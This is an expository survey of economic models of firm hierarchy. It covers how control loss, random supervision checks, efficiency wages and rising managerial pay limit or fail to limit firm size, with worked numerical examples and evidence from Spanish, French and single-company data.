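# Models of Hierarchy That Limit Firm Size Even When Supervision Is Random

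## How control loss limited the firm, and how random checks removed the limit

Economists who model hierarchy treat a firm as a tree, with an owner at the top, layers of supervisors in the middle, and production workers at the bottom. They have long used such models to work out how large a firm can become before further growth stops being profitable. Technology only partly explains the limit, since a company that runs one plant well could buy a second and run it the same way. Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, a survey of the field, remark that it is fairly easy to find reasons for firms to combine but much harder to pin down the costs of size. They repeat the economist Oliver Williamson's question of why two firms can't merge, carry on exactly as before, and have head office step in only where that would clearly raise profit. If this always worked, one big firm would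 never do worse than two small ones.

Loss of control is one possible cost that limits firm size. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that each layer added between top managers and production workers weakens the managers' control, and that the losses accumulate until further growth is unprofitable. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that a firm can escape this limit if its supervisors check on people at unpredictable times. Much of the later work on supervision examines what has to change for the limit to return.

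### The vocabulary of the models

A layer is the set of all employees at the same distance from the owner, and n is the number of layers. The span of control, s, is the number of direct subordinates each supervisor has. With a span of five throughout the firm, the first three layers hold 5, 25 and 125 people. Effort, a, is the share of full work a person does, from 0 to 1. It puts a burden v(a) on that person, which rises faster as effort increases.

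The wage, minus the burden of the work, must also leave an employee at least as well off as the best alternative elsewhere, which economists call the participation constraint. Control loss is the share of intended work or output that is lost between layers because orders, information or effort weaken.

### Williamson's limit

The cost of employing managers is not enough on its own to limit a firm's growth. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, describe a 1960 model by M. Beckmann, who assumed a minimum span of control and a maximum pay gap between neighbouring layers. Under these assumptions, administrative costs grow roughly in proportion to the firm. The cost per worker therefore stays roughly constant, and a firm that earns more than that per worker can keep growing.

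Williamson added a loss that compounds from level to level. He drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or a picture along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognizable cat. Williamson thought that instructions travelling down a firm, and reports travelling up, are distorted in the same way. A top executive also has a fixed amount of attention, so the bigger the firm, the less detail the executive can take in about each part. Both problems arise even when nobody is lazy or dishonest, although conflicting goals make them worse.

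The simplest version of the model appears in Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature. Williamson counts the person at the top as a level, so n levels here means that person plus n − 1 layers of employees. The bottom level has s^(n−1) production workers. At each link in the chain only a fraction ā of the intended work survives, which makes output (ās)^(n−1). Production workers earn w0, and pay rises by a fixed ratio β, greater than 1, with each step up. If each unit of output sells for P after material costs, profit is

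P(ās)^(n−1) − w0[s^(n−1) + βs^(n−2) + … + β^(n−1)].

Provided that the span exceeds the pay ratio, the wage bill in a tall firm is close to w0·s^n/(s − β). Put that approximation into the profit formula, set the derivative with respect to n to zero, and the most profitable number of levels comes out as

best n = 1 + [log(w0/P) + log(s/(s − β)) + log(log s / log(ās))] / log ā.

Whenever ā is below 1, this number is finite. It grows without limit as ā approaches 1, and it also grows with the span.

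With P = 10, w0 = 3, β = 1.5, s = 5 and ā = 0.8, wages per production worker, counting the pay of everyone above, rise from 3.90 with two levels to 4.17 with three and 4.25 with four, and never pass 4.29. Managers are therefore a modest and bounded expense, as Beckmann found. The limit comes from revenue per production worker, which falls by a fifth with every added level, from 8 with two levels to 6.40, 5.12 and then 4.10 with five, when it no longer covers wages. The formula gives a best n of about 4.1. Direct calculation agrees, since a firm with four levels and 125 production workers earns 108.6, while one with five levels loses 112.1. Raising ā to 0.9 doubles the best height to eight levels and raises the number of production workers to 78,125, so the predicted size of the firm is extremely sensitive to ā, whose value here is only an assumption.

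That sensitivity matters because, as Mookherjee stresses, the formal model takes both ā and β as given. Williamson extended the model so that ā falls as the span widens, because a supervisor with more subordinates has less time for each. When ā = exp(−cs²), where c is a constant, larger firms have more levels and narrower spans. Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the choice of formula. In both versions, the limit on firm size depends on the assumption that some control is lost at each link and not recovered at a later one.

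### Checks that nobody can foresee

Calvo and Wellisz tried to explain the loss instead of assuming it. In their model, the fraction that survives each link is the effort an employee chooses to make, which depends on pay and the risk of detection. The steps below follow Mookherjee's account.

Everyone the firm might hire is alike. A person who earns c and works a share a of the week has wellbeing u(c) − v(a), where u rises with earnings. A production worker brings in P·a.

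Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates. If M supervisors each work a share a of the week and have M′ subordinates between them, each subordinate receives aM/M′ weeks of attention. The chance that the firm learns how much a subordinate worked is p = g(aM/M′), where g starts at zero, rises with attention and never exceeds one.

Pay then depends on what the supervisor finds. Someone known to have worked a share a of the week receives that share of the full-time wage w. If the supervisor learns nothing, the firm presumes a full week's work and pays w in full. Detection therefore costs a shirker the pay for the missing hours and nothing more. Knowing this, the employee chooses a to maximize

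p·u(wa) + (1 − p)·u(w) − v(a).

Suppose that an employee values money one for one, that v(a) = 3.125a², that the full-time wage is 6, and that the chance of detection is 5/6. Expected pay is then 5a + 1. Working a little more adds pay at a rate of 5 and burden at a rate of 6.25a, so the employee chooses a = 0.8, where the two rates are equal. The employee expects to earn 5, bears a burden of 2, and takes the job if no alternative is worth more than 3. If the chance of detection is halved and the wage stays at 6, effort drops to 0.4. With P = 10, the amount the employee brings in drops from 8 to 4, but expected pay drops only from 5 to 4.5, because the firm more often pays for hours the employee didn't work.

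This is why an owner who does all the checking alone cannot grow far. The owner has one week of time per week, so each of n* workers has a detection chance of g(1/n*). (The symbol n* counts people in a firm with a single layer. It has nothing to do with the number of layers.) If the owner keeps hiring, the chance of detection falls towards zero and effort goes with it, yet the firm must still pay enough to attract people. Losses then grow without end. Somewhere before that point lies a best number of workers n*, with effort a*, an expected wage W* and a profit of

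π1* = n*(Pa* − W*).

So far the model supports Williamson. When attention is spread over more people, each person works less, and this time the loss follows from incentives.

### Copying the arrangement upwards

Suppose the owner now stops checking production workers and checks supervisors instead. The supervisors are the same kind of people as the production workers, and their job is equally burdensome. If the owner hires n* supervisors at the old wage, each faces the same pay and risk of detection as a production worker did before, so each accepts the job and works a fraction a* of the week.

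Each supervisor in turn needs subordinates, few enough that everyone below gets the same attention as before. Write M_n for the number of production workers in a firm with n layers. The people who check them number M_(n−1), which is also how many production workers the firm had before it added the layer. Equal attention requires

a*·M_(n−1)/M_n = 1/n*.

The span below the owner is therefore a* × n*, slightly less than the owner's span. (In the text, Mookherjee describes the span as n* throughout, but the smaller figure follows from his equation, and his profit formula depends on it.) This step doesn't depend on the height of the firm, so the owner can repeat it for a third layer, a fourth and so on.

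What does one more layer add to profit? The firm gains the output of M_n new production workers and loses the output of the M_(n−1) people who used to produce and now supervise. It pays M_n extra wages. The change in profit is

Pa*(M_n − M_(n−1)) − M_n·W*.

The equal-attention condition means that Pa*·M_(n−1) equals P·M_n/n*. Substituting that in and factoring out M_n/n* leaves

gain from a new layer = (M_n/n*)(π1* − P).

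The gain from adding a layer has the same sign at every height. P is what an owner would bring in by working alone full time. If hiring one layer of workers is more profitable than that (π1* > P), each further layer also raises profit, and by more than the one before, because M_n keeps growing.

Let P = 10, n* = 5, a* = 0.8 and W* = 5. A single layer of five workers earns a profit of 5 × (8 − 5) = 15, which is more than 10. To add a second layer, the five workers become supervisors. They work 0.8 of the week, so each supervises four people instead of the owner's five, and the firm has 20 production workers. This adds (20/5) × 5 = 20 to profit, bringing it to 35. A third layer has 80 workers and adds 80 to profit, bringing it to 115. The total can be checked directly, since the 80 workers bring in 640 and the firm's 105 employees cost 525.

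Williamson would have multiplied 0.8 by itself at each level. In this model, production workers still work 0.8 of the week however many levels the firm has. The firm makes up for its supervisors' idle hours by giving each of them fewer subordinates, which makes the hierarchy narrower.

The outcome depends on wages. Each new production worker brings in 8 but needs a quarter of a supervisor, who would otherwise have been producing, so the firm loses 2 in output. A new layer therefore raises profit only if the expected wage is below 6. At a wage of 6.5, with everything else unchanged, a single layer earns 7.5, and adding a second changes profit by (20/5) × (7.5 − 10) = −10, leaving a loss of 2.5. A third layer would lose another 40. The owner would do better to work alone for 10. In this example, the best choice is either no employees or as many layers as possible. Holmstrom and Tirole find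 the same in a simplified version in which employees either work or shirk. The best size is one person or infinity, which they call "not very satisfactory", and they add that the conclusion is very sensitive to how supervision works.

An owner who can vary wages and spans from layer to layer could do at least as well as one who copies them, so if copying earns unlimited profit, the best arrangement does too. Calvo and Wellisz thus showed that weak incentives alone need not limit a firm's size. Their result does not fully refute Williamson, because it covers only people who hold back effort. Bartlett's drawing of an owl turned into a cat without anyone shirking, and random checks on hours worked would not have prevented that.

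### When people know they are being watched

Checks must be a surprise to remove the limit. Calvo and Wellisz also considered the case in which employees know exactly when a supervisor is watching. Employees then work only during those hours, so the share of time they work equals the share of time they are watched.

Under that rule, one hour of supervision produces one hour of work. To keep 100 production workers busy for half the week each, the firm needs 50 weeks of supervision. Supervisors also work only while someone watches them, so the layer above must supply 50 weeks of watching, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week. Adding layers doesn't reduce this requirement. All the production workers together can therefore do at most one week of work, and the firm's revenue can never exceed P, the amount the owner could have earned alone without paying any wages.

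Random checks break that one-for-one link because a worker who cannot tell which hours will be checked has to treat every hour as if it might be. In the example above, the owner's one week of checking kept five people working for 0.8 of the week each, or four weeks of work in total. Each layer below multiplies that total by four again.

The strict cap depends on supervisors watching one person at a time. If a supervisor on a raised platform could watch four people at once, each hour of watching would again yield four hours of work, even with every check announced in advance. Calvo and Wellisz write only that loss of control "may" limit the firm when employees know the times of the checks. They write that the height of the hierarchy sets no limit when employees do not know the times.

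### Profit per production worker as a test

Both results depend on how profit per production worker (total profit divided by the number of people on the bottom layer) changes as the firm adds layers. The table compares the example of compounding loss (ā = 0.8) with the example of random checks (W* = 5).

| Layers of employees | Compounding loss: production workers | Total profit | Profit per production worker | Random checks: production workers | Total profit | Profit per production worker |
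|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20.5 | 4.10 | 5 | 15 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 25 | 55.8 | 2.23 | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 125 | 108.6 | 0.87 | 80 | 115 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 625 | −112.1 | −0.18 | 320 | 435 | 1.36 |

Profit per production worker falls in both columns, but only compounding loss limits the firm's size. With random checks, profit per production worker falls because each new layer of supervisors adds wages. Each layer is a quarter the size of the one below, so the wages per production worker are 5 for the worker, 1.25 for the first layer of supervisors, 0.31 for the second, and so on. These wages total at most 6.67 while revenue stays at 8, so profit per production worker never drops below 1.33. An owner who can quadruple the workforce at that margin has no reason to stop. With compounding loss, the wages also level off, but revenue per worker keeps falling and eventually drops below them.

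In general, a firm's size has no limit if profit per production worker stays above some positive constant however many layers the firm adds. A best size exists if that profit turns negative as layers are added, or if it shrinks faster than the workforce grows. If it shrinks more slowly than the workforce grows, total profit keeps rising. For example, if each added layer halved profit per worker but quadrupled the number of workers, total profit would double.

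### What the proof takes for granted

In this model, only production workers' effort makes output. Supervisors matter only because they might check the people below them, so a smaller span can offset a supervisor's idle hours. *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) instead lets managers' effort enter production directly.

The firm can also check supervisors as directly as it checks workers. The copying step needs this because a supervisor works a* only if someone above has the same chance of discovering the supervisor's true hours. Discovering a machinist's true hours may be easy, but it is less obvious how anyone would discover that a foreman spent an afternoon without supervising. Datta (1996), in *On Control Losses in Hierarchies*, reviews the models up to that date and concludes that firms can grow indefinitely without much difficulty when supervisors observe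 effort directly, and that growth becomes harder when the firm has to judge supervisors by the quality of the shop floor's output.

Supervisors also report what they find. Their pay depends on their own hours, not on what they write about others, so they have no reason to lie unless a subordinate gives them one. In the example with a full-time wage of 6, an employee caught working only 0.8 of the week loses 1.2 in pay, and so might offer the supervisor part of that sum to report no shortfall.

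Finally, the model assumes that the price stays the same however much the firm sells. With n* = 5, a* = 0.8 and W* = 5, a new layer raises profit only while P is above 8.33. A firm that quadruples its output with each layer could easily push the price down that far. Demand would then limit the firm's size, but it would limit a firm whose employees never shirked just as much.

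## Pay that must rise towards the top, and limits on punishment

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, an employee caught shirking loses pay only for the missing hours. Mookherjee describes a harsher rule, adopted by Qian, that takes away the whole wage. This rule makes it easy to calculate the lowest wage at which people will work, and from that the cost of each added layer.

### The lowest wage at which people work

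Suppose a supervisor with s subordinates has time to check one of them and picks that one at random. Each subordinate then faces a 1/s chance of a check. Let v be the burden of doing the required work. Any shortfall costs the whole wage, so an employee who is going to shirk may as well do nothing at all. Someone who works ends up with w − v. Someone who does nothing keeps the wage unless the check comes, which is worth (1 − 1/s)w on average. Working is at least as good when w/s ≥ v, so the lowest wage that makes people work is

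w = s·v.

Economists call this the incentive-compatible wage, or efficiency wage. A person with no better alternative would take the job for v if the firm could see everyone's work. The other (s − 1)v is a rent, which the firm pays only so that employees have something to lose. With a span of 5, people earn 5v, including 4v of rent. If an employee had an alternative worth more than 4v, the firm would have to match it, and the risk of detection would no longer determine the wage.

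Everyone in a team earns a wage proportional to the span, so the cost of a team grows with the square of its size. An owner who supervises 25 workers without help must pay each of them 25v, or 625v in total. If the owner instead hires five supervisors who watch five workers each, all 30 employees will work for 5v each, and the total drops to 150v.

Chen (2014), in *Management Quality, Firm Organization and International Trade*, builds a model of a whole economy around this trade-off. A firm that expands without adding a layer must widen its spans and raise pay. Adding a layer narrows the spans and lowers pay in the existing layers, but the firm must also pay the new layer. Larger firms therefore choose more layers. Each firm stops growing when customers will no longer buy more at a profitable price, so supervision doesn't cap firm size in this model.

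### Fines, bonds and the need for layers

The rent exists because of limited liability, a floor on punishment. The owner can withhold pay but cannot fine employees or charge them a fee in advance. Suppose instead that the owner could also impose a fine F. Someone caught shirking would then lose w + F, and people would work as long as

w + F ≥ s·v.

A fine of (s − 1)v brings the wage down to v and removes the rent. An owner with 1,000 workers could check one of them, pay everyone v, and threaten a fine of 999v. The wage bill would be 1,000v. Without fines, each worker would need 1,000v, for a total of 1,000,000v. If fines had no upper limit, the owner could keep hiring without ever adding a supervisor.

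Limited liability is thus the reason for having layers in this model. It also sets a best size for a firm with only one. If each worker brings in 10 and v is 1, a single layer of s workers earns s(10 − s), which is highest with five workers. But limited liability doesn't stop the owner from adding layers. With a span of 5, profit is 25 with one layer, 100 with two and 475 with three. (Limited liability also matters when managers write contracts with their own subordinates, but there it affects how much profit each level can keep.)

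An employee could get around the floor on punishment by posting a bond of (s − 1)v on joining, which the firm would return at the end unless a supervisor had found shirking. The bond has the same effect as a fine, so the wage could again fall to v. People who want jobs that carry a rent should be willing to post a bond, so it is puzzling that any rent survives.

One objection to bonds is that many people don't have the money to post them. With a span of 10, the bond is nine times the burden of the job, and a lender would want some assurance that the borrower won't shirk and lose the bond. A smaller bond still helps, because each unit of bond lowers the wage by one unit.

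Another reply is that a firm holding a bond gains by accusing honest employees. But a firm that withholds pay has the same temptation, since a false accusation is worth s·v to the firm under either arrangement. The reply is stronger when the punishment is dismissal from a well-paid job. Grobovšek (2020), in *Managerial Delegation, Law Enforcement, and Aggregate Productivity*, points out that a firm's threats to dismiss, and its promises not to, are credible when it doesn't care which worker it employs. The replacement would earn the same wage, so the firm gains nothing by dismissing an honest employee unless it can also keep a bond.

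Whichever side is right about bonds, bonds can only lower the wage bill, so they cannot restore a limit on the size of the firm. The limit would have to come from something that raises the wage bill as the firm adds layers.

### Adding up the wages

If every supervisor has the same span, everyone in the firm faces the same risk of detection and earns the same wage, s·v. For each production worker there is 1/s of a supervisor in the layer above, 1/s² in the layer above that, and so on. The wage bill per production worker in a firm with n layers of employees is therefore

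s·v(1 + 1/s + 1/s² + … + 1/s^(n−1)),

which never exceeds s²v/(s − 1), however large n becomes. With a span of 2, the ceiling is 4v. It is 4.5v with a span of 3, 6.25v with a span of 5 and 11.1v with a span of 10. Very narrow spans keep wages low but require many supervisors, and the cheapest balance in a tall firm is a span of 2.

If a production worker brings in more than this ceiling, the owner can add layers forever. Calvo and Wellisz's proof uses the same test, that one layer of workers must earn the owner more than working alone. One layer earns s(P − s·v), which exceeds P exactly when P > s²v/(s − 1).

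So the rents from limited liability are a fixed cost per production worker, and a firm that can afford them with three layers can usually still do so with thirty. But this calculation holds only if everyone earns the same, and in most firms a foreman earns more than a machinist.

### When each level earns more than the one below

Now let pay rise by a fixed ratio β with each level, as it does in Williamson's model, starting from w0 for production workers. Each layer has 1/s as many people as the one below, and each of them earns β times as much. The layer's total pay is therefore β/s times that of the layer below. Per production worker, the firm's whole wage bill is

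w0[1 + β/s + (β/s)² + … + (β/s)^(n−1)].

If β is smaller than s, each layer costs less than the one below it, and the total wage bill never exceeds w0·s/(s − β). If β equals s, every layer costs as much as all the production workers, so the bill is n·w0 and keeps growing as layers are added. If β is larger than s, each layer costs more than the one below it, and the bill grows at an increasing rate.

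Beckmann's result that administrative cost grows roughly in line with the firm holds only if the highest pay ratio he allowed is below the lowest span. With a ratio of at most 1.5 and a span of at least 5, managers' pay adds no more than 0.43·w0 per production worker, because β/(s − β) is at most 1.5/3.5. If the ratio equaled the span, administrative cost per worker would rise by w0 with every layer.

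In *Production and Administration Cost in Relation to Size of Firm*, Melman (1954) found that larger American manufacturers spent less on administration per dollar of sales than smaller ones. But firms that had grown past the point where administration paid for itself might have shrunk or failed before they could appear in such data.

The table shows how the limit returns, using the wage bill per production worker at three pay ratios. Each production worker brings in 10 and earns 1, and the span is 5. All the figures are illustrative and come from no published model.

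| Pay ratio β | 1 layer | 5 layers | 9 layers | 10 layers | Most profitable number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 3.36 | 4.33 | 4.46 | No limit |
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 7.44 | 20.80 | 25.96 | 5 |

When the ratio equals the span, a firm with n layers has 5^n production workers and earns 10 − n on each, so total profit is

5^n(10 − n).

Profit rises from 45 with one layer to 781,250 with eight and 1,953,125 with nine, because the workforce grows faster than profit per worker shrinks. At ten layers, wages equal revenue and profit is zero.

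The most profitable firm in this example is absurdly large, with almost two million production workers. Each of the five people in its top layer earns 390,625 times as much as a production worker. A pay ratio equal to the span limits the firm's size in principle, but the pay structure would look impossible long before the firm reached that limit.

A ratio slightly below the span can also limit the firm's size, because the ceiling on the wage bill may exceed the revenue a worker brings in. In the example, the firm can grow without limit as long as β is no higher than 4.5. At 4.6, the ceiling is 12.5, and wages overtake revenue at the twentieth layer.

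### Ability that is worth more at the top

Supervision alone gives little reason for pay to rise this quickly. In the formula w = s·v, a person's pay depends on the span of that person's own supervisor. Pay therefore rises towards the top only if spans are wider there or if the work is more burdensome. (Qian's model, in which supervisors' effort affects output directly, does have pay and effort rising towards the top.)

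Pay may also rise towards the top because people differ in ability. Calvo and Wellisz (1979), in *Hierarchy, Ability, and Income Distribution*, allow some people to be better supervisors than others. According to a summary in *Compensation and Span of Control in Hierarchical Organizations* (Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás, 2002), more able people should then hold higher positions, earn more and have more subordinates.

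For example, suppose a firm has a span of 5 and layers of 5, 25 and 125 people, and one supervisor can check twice as many people per week as anyone else. That supervisor can manage ten subordinates without the firm raising the subordinates' pay. In the middle layer, the supervisor would add five production workers to the firm. In the top layer, the supervisor would add five supervisors and, through them, 25 production workers. Each step up multiplies the number of extra production workers by the span.

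If rival firms bid for such people until their pay absorbed the whole gain, the premium for ability would also grow by a factor of about the span with each level, which is the case where β approaches s. Calvo and Wellisz fixed the number of layers in this model, so it doesn't show whether the premium would eventually stop a firm from adding layers.

Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás let the number of layers vary. In their model, the firm loses some control at each level, and abler subordinates reduce the loss but cost more. If the top manager could hire deputies of equal ability at an ordinary wage, the firm could replicate itself indefinitely, much as in the 1978 proof. They rule this out by assuming that competition raises the pay of such deputies to what they could earn by running firms themselves, so the firm gains nothing extra by copying its top manager.

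They work through one numerical case. Profit, measured in units of the top manager's market pay, rises from 0.25 with one level of subordinates to 0.84 with three and 1.00 with four, then drops to 0.94 with five. With four levels, their pay formula implies that each level earns between 7.2 and 7.7 times as much as the one below, while spans lie between 8.3 and 8.5. The pay ratio stays below the span, but the firm still has a best size because high pay and loss of control together limit its growth, though neither would necessarily do so alone.

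### Managers who can divert revenue

Grobovšek gives a more direct reason for pay to grow with the size of the group a manager controls. In this model, the firm's revenue passes up through every layer of managers, and the managers in each layer handle equal shares of it. A supermarket cashier can't steal much, because machines record each sale. A store manager can falsify reports, and managers at a regional office handle the takings of many stores.

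A manager can take some share of that money without facing charges, and the share is larger when enforcement is weaker. At the end of the year the firm discovers any theft and dismisses the thief. To keep managers honest, it has to make their jobs worth more than the money they could take. Each manager therefore earns a base wage plus a premium proportional to the revenue they handle.

Suppose the required premium is 1% of the revenue handled, and the firm takes in 1,000. In a layer of 25 managers, each handles 40 and earns a premium of 0.4, for a total of 10. In a layer of five, each handles 200 and earns a premium of 2, which also totals 10. Every layer costs the same share of revenue, however few people it has. This is the case β = s again, since the premium per person is multiplied by the span at each step up. If the premium were 10% of revenue, ten layers of managers would use up all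 the firm's revenue.

The model assumes that the firm must prevent all theft, which Grobovšek acknowledges may not be the best choice. Allowing theft would not obviously remove the limit on firm size, because managers in every layer could then take their share of the revenue that passed through it, although the firm might recover some of the loss by paying them less.

The severity of the limit depends on the law. Grobovšek fits the model to French data and finds that managers there could divert about 2.6% of the revenue they handle. The prospect of losing a well-paid job deters much of this, so the firm needs a pay premium of only about a quarter of the sum at risk, or roughly 0.6% of revenue per layer. At that rate, firms could have more than 150 layers of middle managers if diversion were the only limit. The largest firms in the fitted model have six, mainly because their prices drop as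 they sell more and because extra workers add less and less output when managers' time is stretched.

With no enforcement, the premium rises to about 24% of revenue per layer. Premiums for four layers of middle managers would use up nearly all the revenue before the firm paid any base wages. Grobovšek calculates that the typical employee would then work in a firm with 1.1 layers of management, counting the entrepreneur, compared with 5.3 in France. The average firm with employees would shrink from 20.8 people to 3.7. So diversion could severely limit firm size in countries where courts are slow or expensive, but it explains little about the size of the largest companies in countries where courts work well.

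### Pay ratios and spans in real firms

Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás estimated the two quantities that matter for the limit, the pay ratio and the span, using records from 1990 to 1992 on 9,694 managers in 669 Spanish firms. They compared the two at five steps of the hierarchy in each of four areas: production, marketing, finance and personnel. The span was larger than the pay ratio in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and 17 of those differences were statistically significant at the 10% level or better. The difference in the remaining comparison was not significant.

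The gap between the pay ratio and the span of control was widest at the top. General managers earned between 1.3 and 1.6 times as much as the managers directly below them, and their estimated spans were between 3.5 and 4.8. The gap could be narrow lower down, where division managers in production earned 1.16 times as much as their subordinates and had an estimated span of 1.21. Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás cite an estimate that the chief executive of a large American company earns 2.5 times as much as the first vice president, a higher ratio but still below any usual span.

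Pay can also be compared with the total number of people a manager controls. If pay is proportional to that number raised to a power e, each step up multiplies the number by the span s and pay by s^e, so the pay ratio is below the span whenever e is below 1. Goubko and Mishin find the same dividing line in their own model, in which managers' pay just covers the cost of their work. The firm has a best size if e is above 1, but there may be no limit if e is below 1. They report that studies of managers' pay put e between 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a pay ratio between 1.4 and 1.9 for a span of 5.

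These figures suggest that pay does not limit most existing firms, but they don't show what would happen if the firms added more layers. In Grobovšek's model, a junior manager's premium is small compared with the base wage, so the pay ratio between neighbouring layers starts low and rises towards the top. In the largest fitted firms, the premium over a production worker's wage is 5.7% in the lowest layer of managers, 107% in the fifth and 255% in the sixth, and the pay ratio rises from 1.04 at the bottom to 1.71 at the top. Each layer has about 2.4 times as many managers as the one above it, and the pay ratio would approach 2.4 if the hierarchy grew taller. Someone who measured only the lower layers would conclude that the pay ratio was far below the dividing line.

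The argument therefore depends on whether managers' premiums grow in proportion to the money they handle. Grobovšek tested this with records of about 27,000 French employees who changed employers between 2012 and 2013. The lowest of three management grades paid 7.3% more than a job outside management, the middle grade 24.3% more and the highest 29.3% more. Because the test compares the same person's pay in different jobs, fixed differences in ability cannot explain the pattern.

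The premium also rose with revenue per manager, as the model predicts, but only slightly. For the highest grade, doubling revenue per manager went with a premium about 2 percentage points higher, whereas the premium would have doubled if it were proportional to revenue per manager. Revenue per manager is a rough measure of what one person could steal, so the true relationship may be stronger. Still, the limit on firm size depends on the strength of the effect, and the data support its direction much better than its strength.

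Ability probably explains much of the rest. In the Spanish data, differences in education, age and time in the job accounted for about half of the variation in pay that goes with rank. The other half could reflect incentives, but also skills the records didn't capture.

### A test inside one company

Surveys of many firms rarely show who reports to whom. In *Testing Models of Hierarchy*, Smeets and Warzynski (2006) used a large European high-tech manufacturer's monthly personnel records from January 1997 to May 2004, which named each employee's manager. They asked whether managers with larger teams earned more, as several theories of hierarchy predict, including Qian's model of supervision.

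Managers responsible for more workers earned slightly more. From 1997 to 2001, a manager whose team was twice the average size earned 2.8% more than one with an average team of about 28, after allowing for age, education, time at the firm and rank. A middle manager indirectly responsible for twice the average number of workers earned 4.1% more. After September 2001, the figures were 1.9% and 3.2%. Managers with larger teams received larger bonuses in the first period but smaller ones in the second.

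In the records, the pay ratio is again well below the span. In the first period, managers earned about 1.4 times as much as comparable workers, and middle managers earned about 1.3 times as much as managers. A middle manager typically had around three managers as direct subordinates, along with a separate team.

A link between pay and team size doesn't show that supervision is the cause. Smeets and Warzynski found that managers with larger teams were also more likely to be promoted, and that those who were promoted went on to control larger groups. Both findings fit a firm that gradually learns who is good at managing and gives those people more to manage. The published version, *Too many theories, too few facts?* (Smeets and Warzynski, 2008), compares the results with several competing theories. *Performance, Career Dynamics, and Span of Control* (Smeets, Waldman and Warzynski, 2019) also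 used records from a single firm and found evidence for the explanation based on ability, in which a good manager's decisions are worth more when they affect more people, and firms revise their view of each manager over time.

The test also barely tests the formula w = s·v, because it relates managers' pay to the size of their own teams, while the formula concerns the pay of the people they watch. The formula implies that a worker in a team of 30 should earn twice as much as a similar worker in a team of 15. In May 2004, teams at this company ranged from one person to 286, with a median of 16, so the formula would imply enormous differences in pay between workers doing equally burdensome jobs. Yet age, education, sex, time at the firm, rank and the month together explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of pay from 2001 to 2004, which leaves little room for differences that large.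 Either the chance of detection falls much more slowly than 1/s as a team grows, perhaps because managers can see the results of many people's work at once, or most people at this company worked for reasons other than the fear of losing their pay.

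## Supervisors whose own effort is costly and affects output

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, a smaller team makes up for a supervisor's idle hours, but it can't in Qian's, because there a manager's effort multiplies the output of everyone below them.

### Output as a product of efforts

Let a_k be the effort of the people at level k, counting upwards from the production workers at level 1. If the firm has M production workers, and a full week's work by one of them brings in P, then in Mookherjee's account of the model

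revenue = P·M·a_1·a_2·…·a_n.

Qian's formula multiplies together the effort of every layer, while Calvo and Wellisz's includes only the production workers' effort, a_1. In a three-layer firm where everybody works 0.8 of the week, each production worker brings in 0.512P under Qian's formula and 0.8P under Calvo and Wellisz's. Williamson assumed a compounding loss of this kind, but in Qian's model the owner chooses its size. To get more effort from a layer, the owner has to pay more, because the incentive-compatible wage s·v(a) rises with effort.

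In Qian's model, the owner chooses the number of layers and the span, effort and pay in each. *Optimal Organizational Hierarchies in Firms* (Mishin, 2007) explains that Qian treats the number of people in each layer as continuous. This makes it possible to solve for all these quantities together using optimal control, a calculus technique.

In the simplest version, people either work fully or not at all. A firm that wants any output needs everyone to work, so the best hierarchy has the lowest wage bill. With 64 production workers, for instance, the bill falls from 4,096v if the owner supervises everyone to 336v with layers of 4, 16 and 64 people, and to 252v with six layers and a span of 2. As Mookherjee notes, this version is the same as Calvo and Wellisz's, and a firm that can also choose its number of workers has no limit on its size.

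Qian's main results concern the version in which effort can take any value between 0 and 1. In the best hierarchy, both pay and effort rise with rank. If the hierarchy expands without better technology, production workers exert less effort and earn less, while top managers exert more and earn more, so pay becomes more unequal.

Effort rises with rank because a manager's effort affects more people than a worker's does. With a span of 5, a manager at level 3 has 25 production workers below them. If that manager works 1% harder, the firm gains as much output as if all 25 had worked 1% harder, but it pays only one person for the extra effort.

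According to Goubko and Mishin, Qian also shows that the best span is always greater than e, about 2.72. This bound comes from treating the number of layers as continuous. If everyone works fully, the cheapest span is then exactly e, whereas it is 2 when the number of layers must be whole. When people work less than fully, an extra layer reduces output as well as adding wages, so the firm does better with fewer layers and wider spans.

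### Whether Qian's firm has a best size

Economists disagree about whether the model limits firm size. Mookherjee thinks it does if the burden v(a) grows without bound as effort approaches a full week. No finite wage would then induce full effort, so some output would be lost at every level. Mookherjee concludes that these losses accumulate from level to level until a taller firm earns nothing.

Chen holds that Qian's firm has no optimal size because Qian assumes its size. Qian fixes the firm's capital and has it use capital and labour in fixed proportions, such as one operator per machine. The amount of capital therefore determines the number of production workers before the owner makes any decision about the hierarchy. Chen adds that the firm would become infinitely large if the owner could choose the amount of capital, and credits this point to Meagher (2003), in *Generalizing incentives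 and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy*.

Goubko and Mishin report that profit in Qian's model always rises with the size of the firm, though at a falling rate. They conclude that Qian agrees with Beckmann that a management hierarchy cannot limit a firm's growth. This is compatible with Chen's reading, because Qian can calculate the maximum profit for each given size. If that maximum always rises with size, an owner who could choose the size would always want a larger firm.

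Meagher's own findings are harder to explain. In Meagher's model, the owner chooses the size of the hierarchy, and better information technology makes hierarchies larger. Meagher says historical work on the rise of the modern corporation confirms this prediction. A hierarchy can only become larger if its best size was finite to begin with, so the model probably contains some restraint on growth that Qian's lacks, such as demand that weakens as the firm sells more.

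Mookherjee also makes a more basic objection: the limit, if it exists, comes entirely from the extra effort terms in the revenue formula, which Qian doesn't explain. A supervisor's idleness already makes subordinates more tempted to shirk, so it is unclear why it should also reduce output directly. Managers presumably have other duties, and if a foreman forgets to order steel, machinists who work a full week will still produce less. But a model based on such duties would need to describe them, and output in that model might not be proportional to the foreman's hours.

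### Losses that shrink with rank

The argument that losses must cascade has a gap. Mookherjee assumes that everyone's effort stays below a common ceiling that is less than 1, but effort can be below 1 at every level and still get closer to 1 with each step up.

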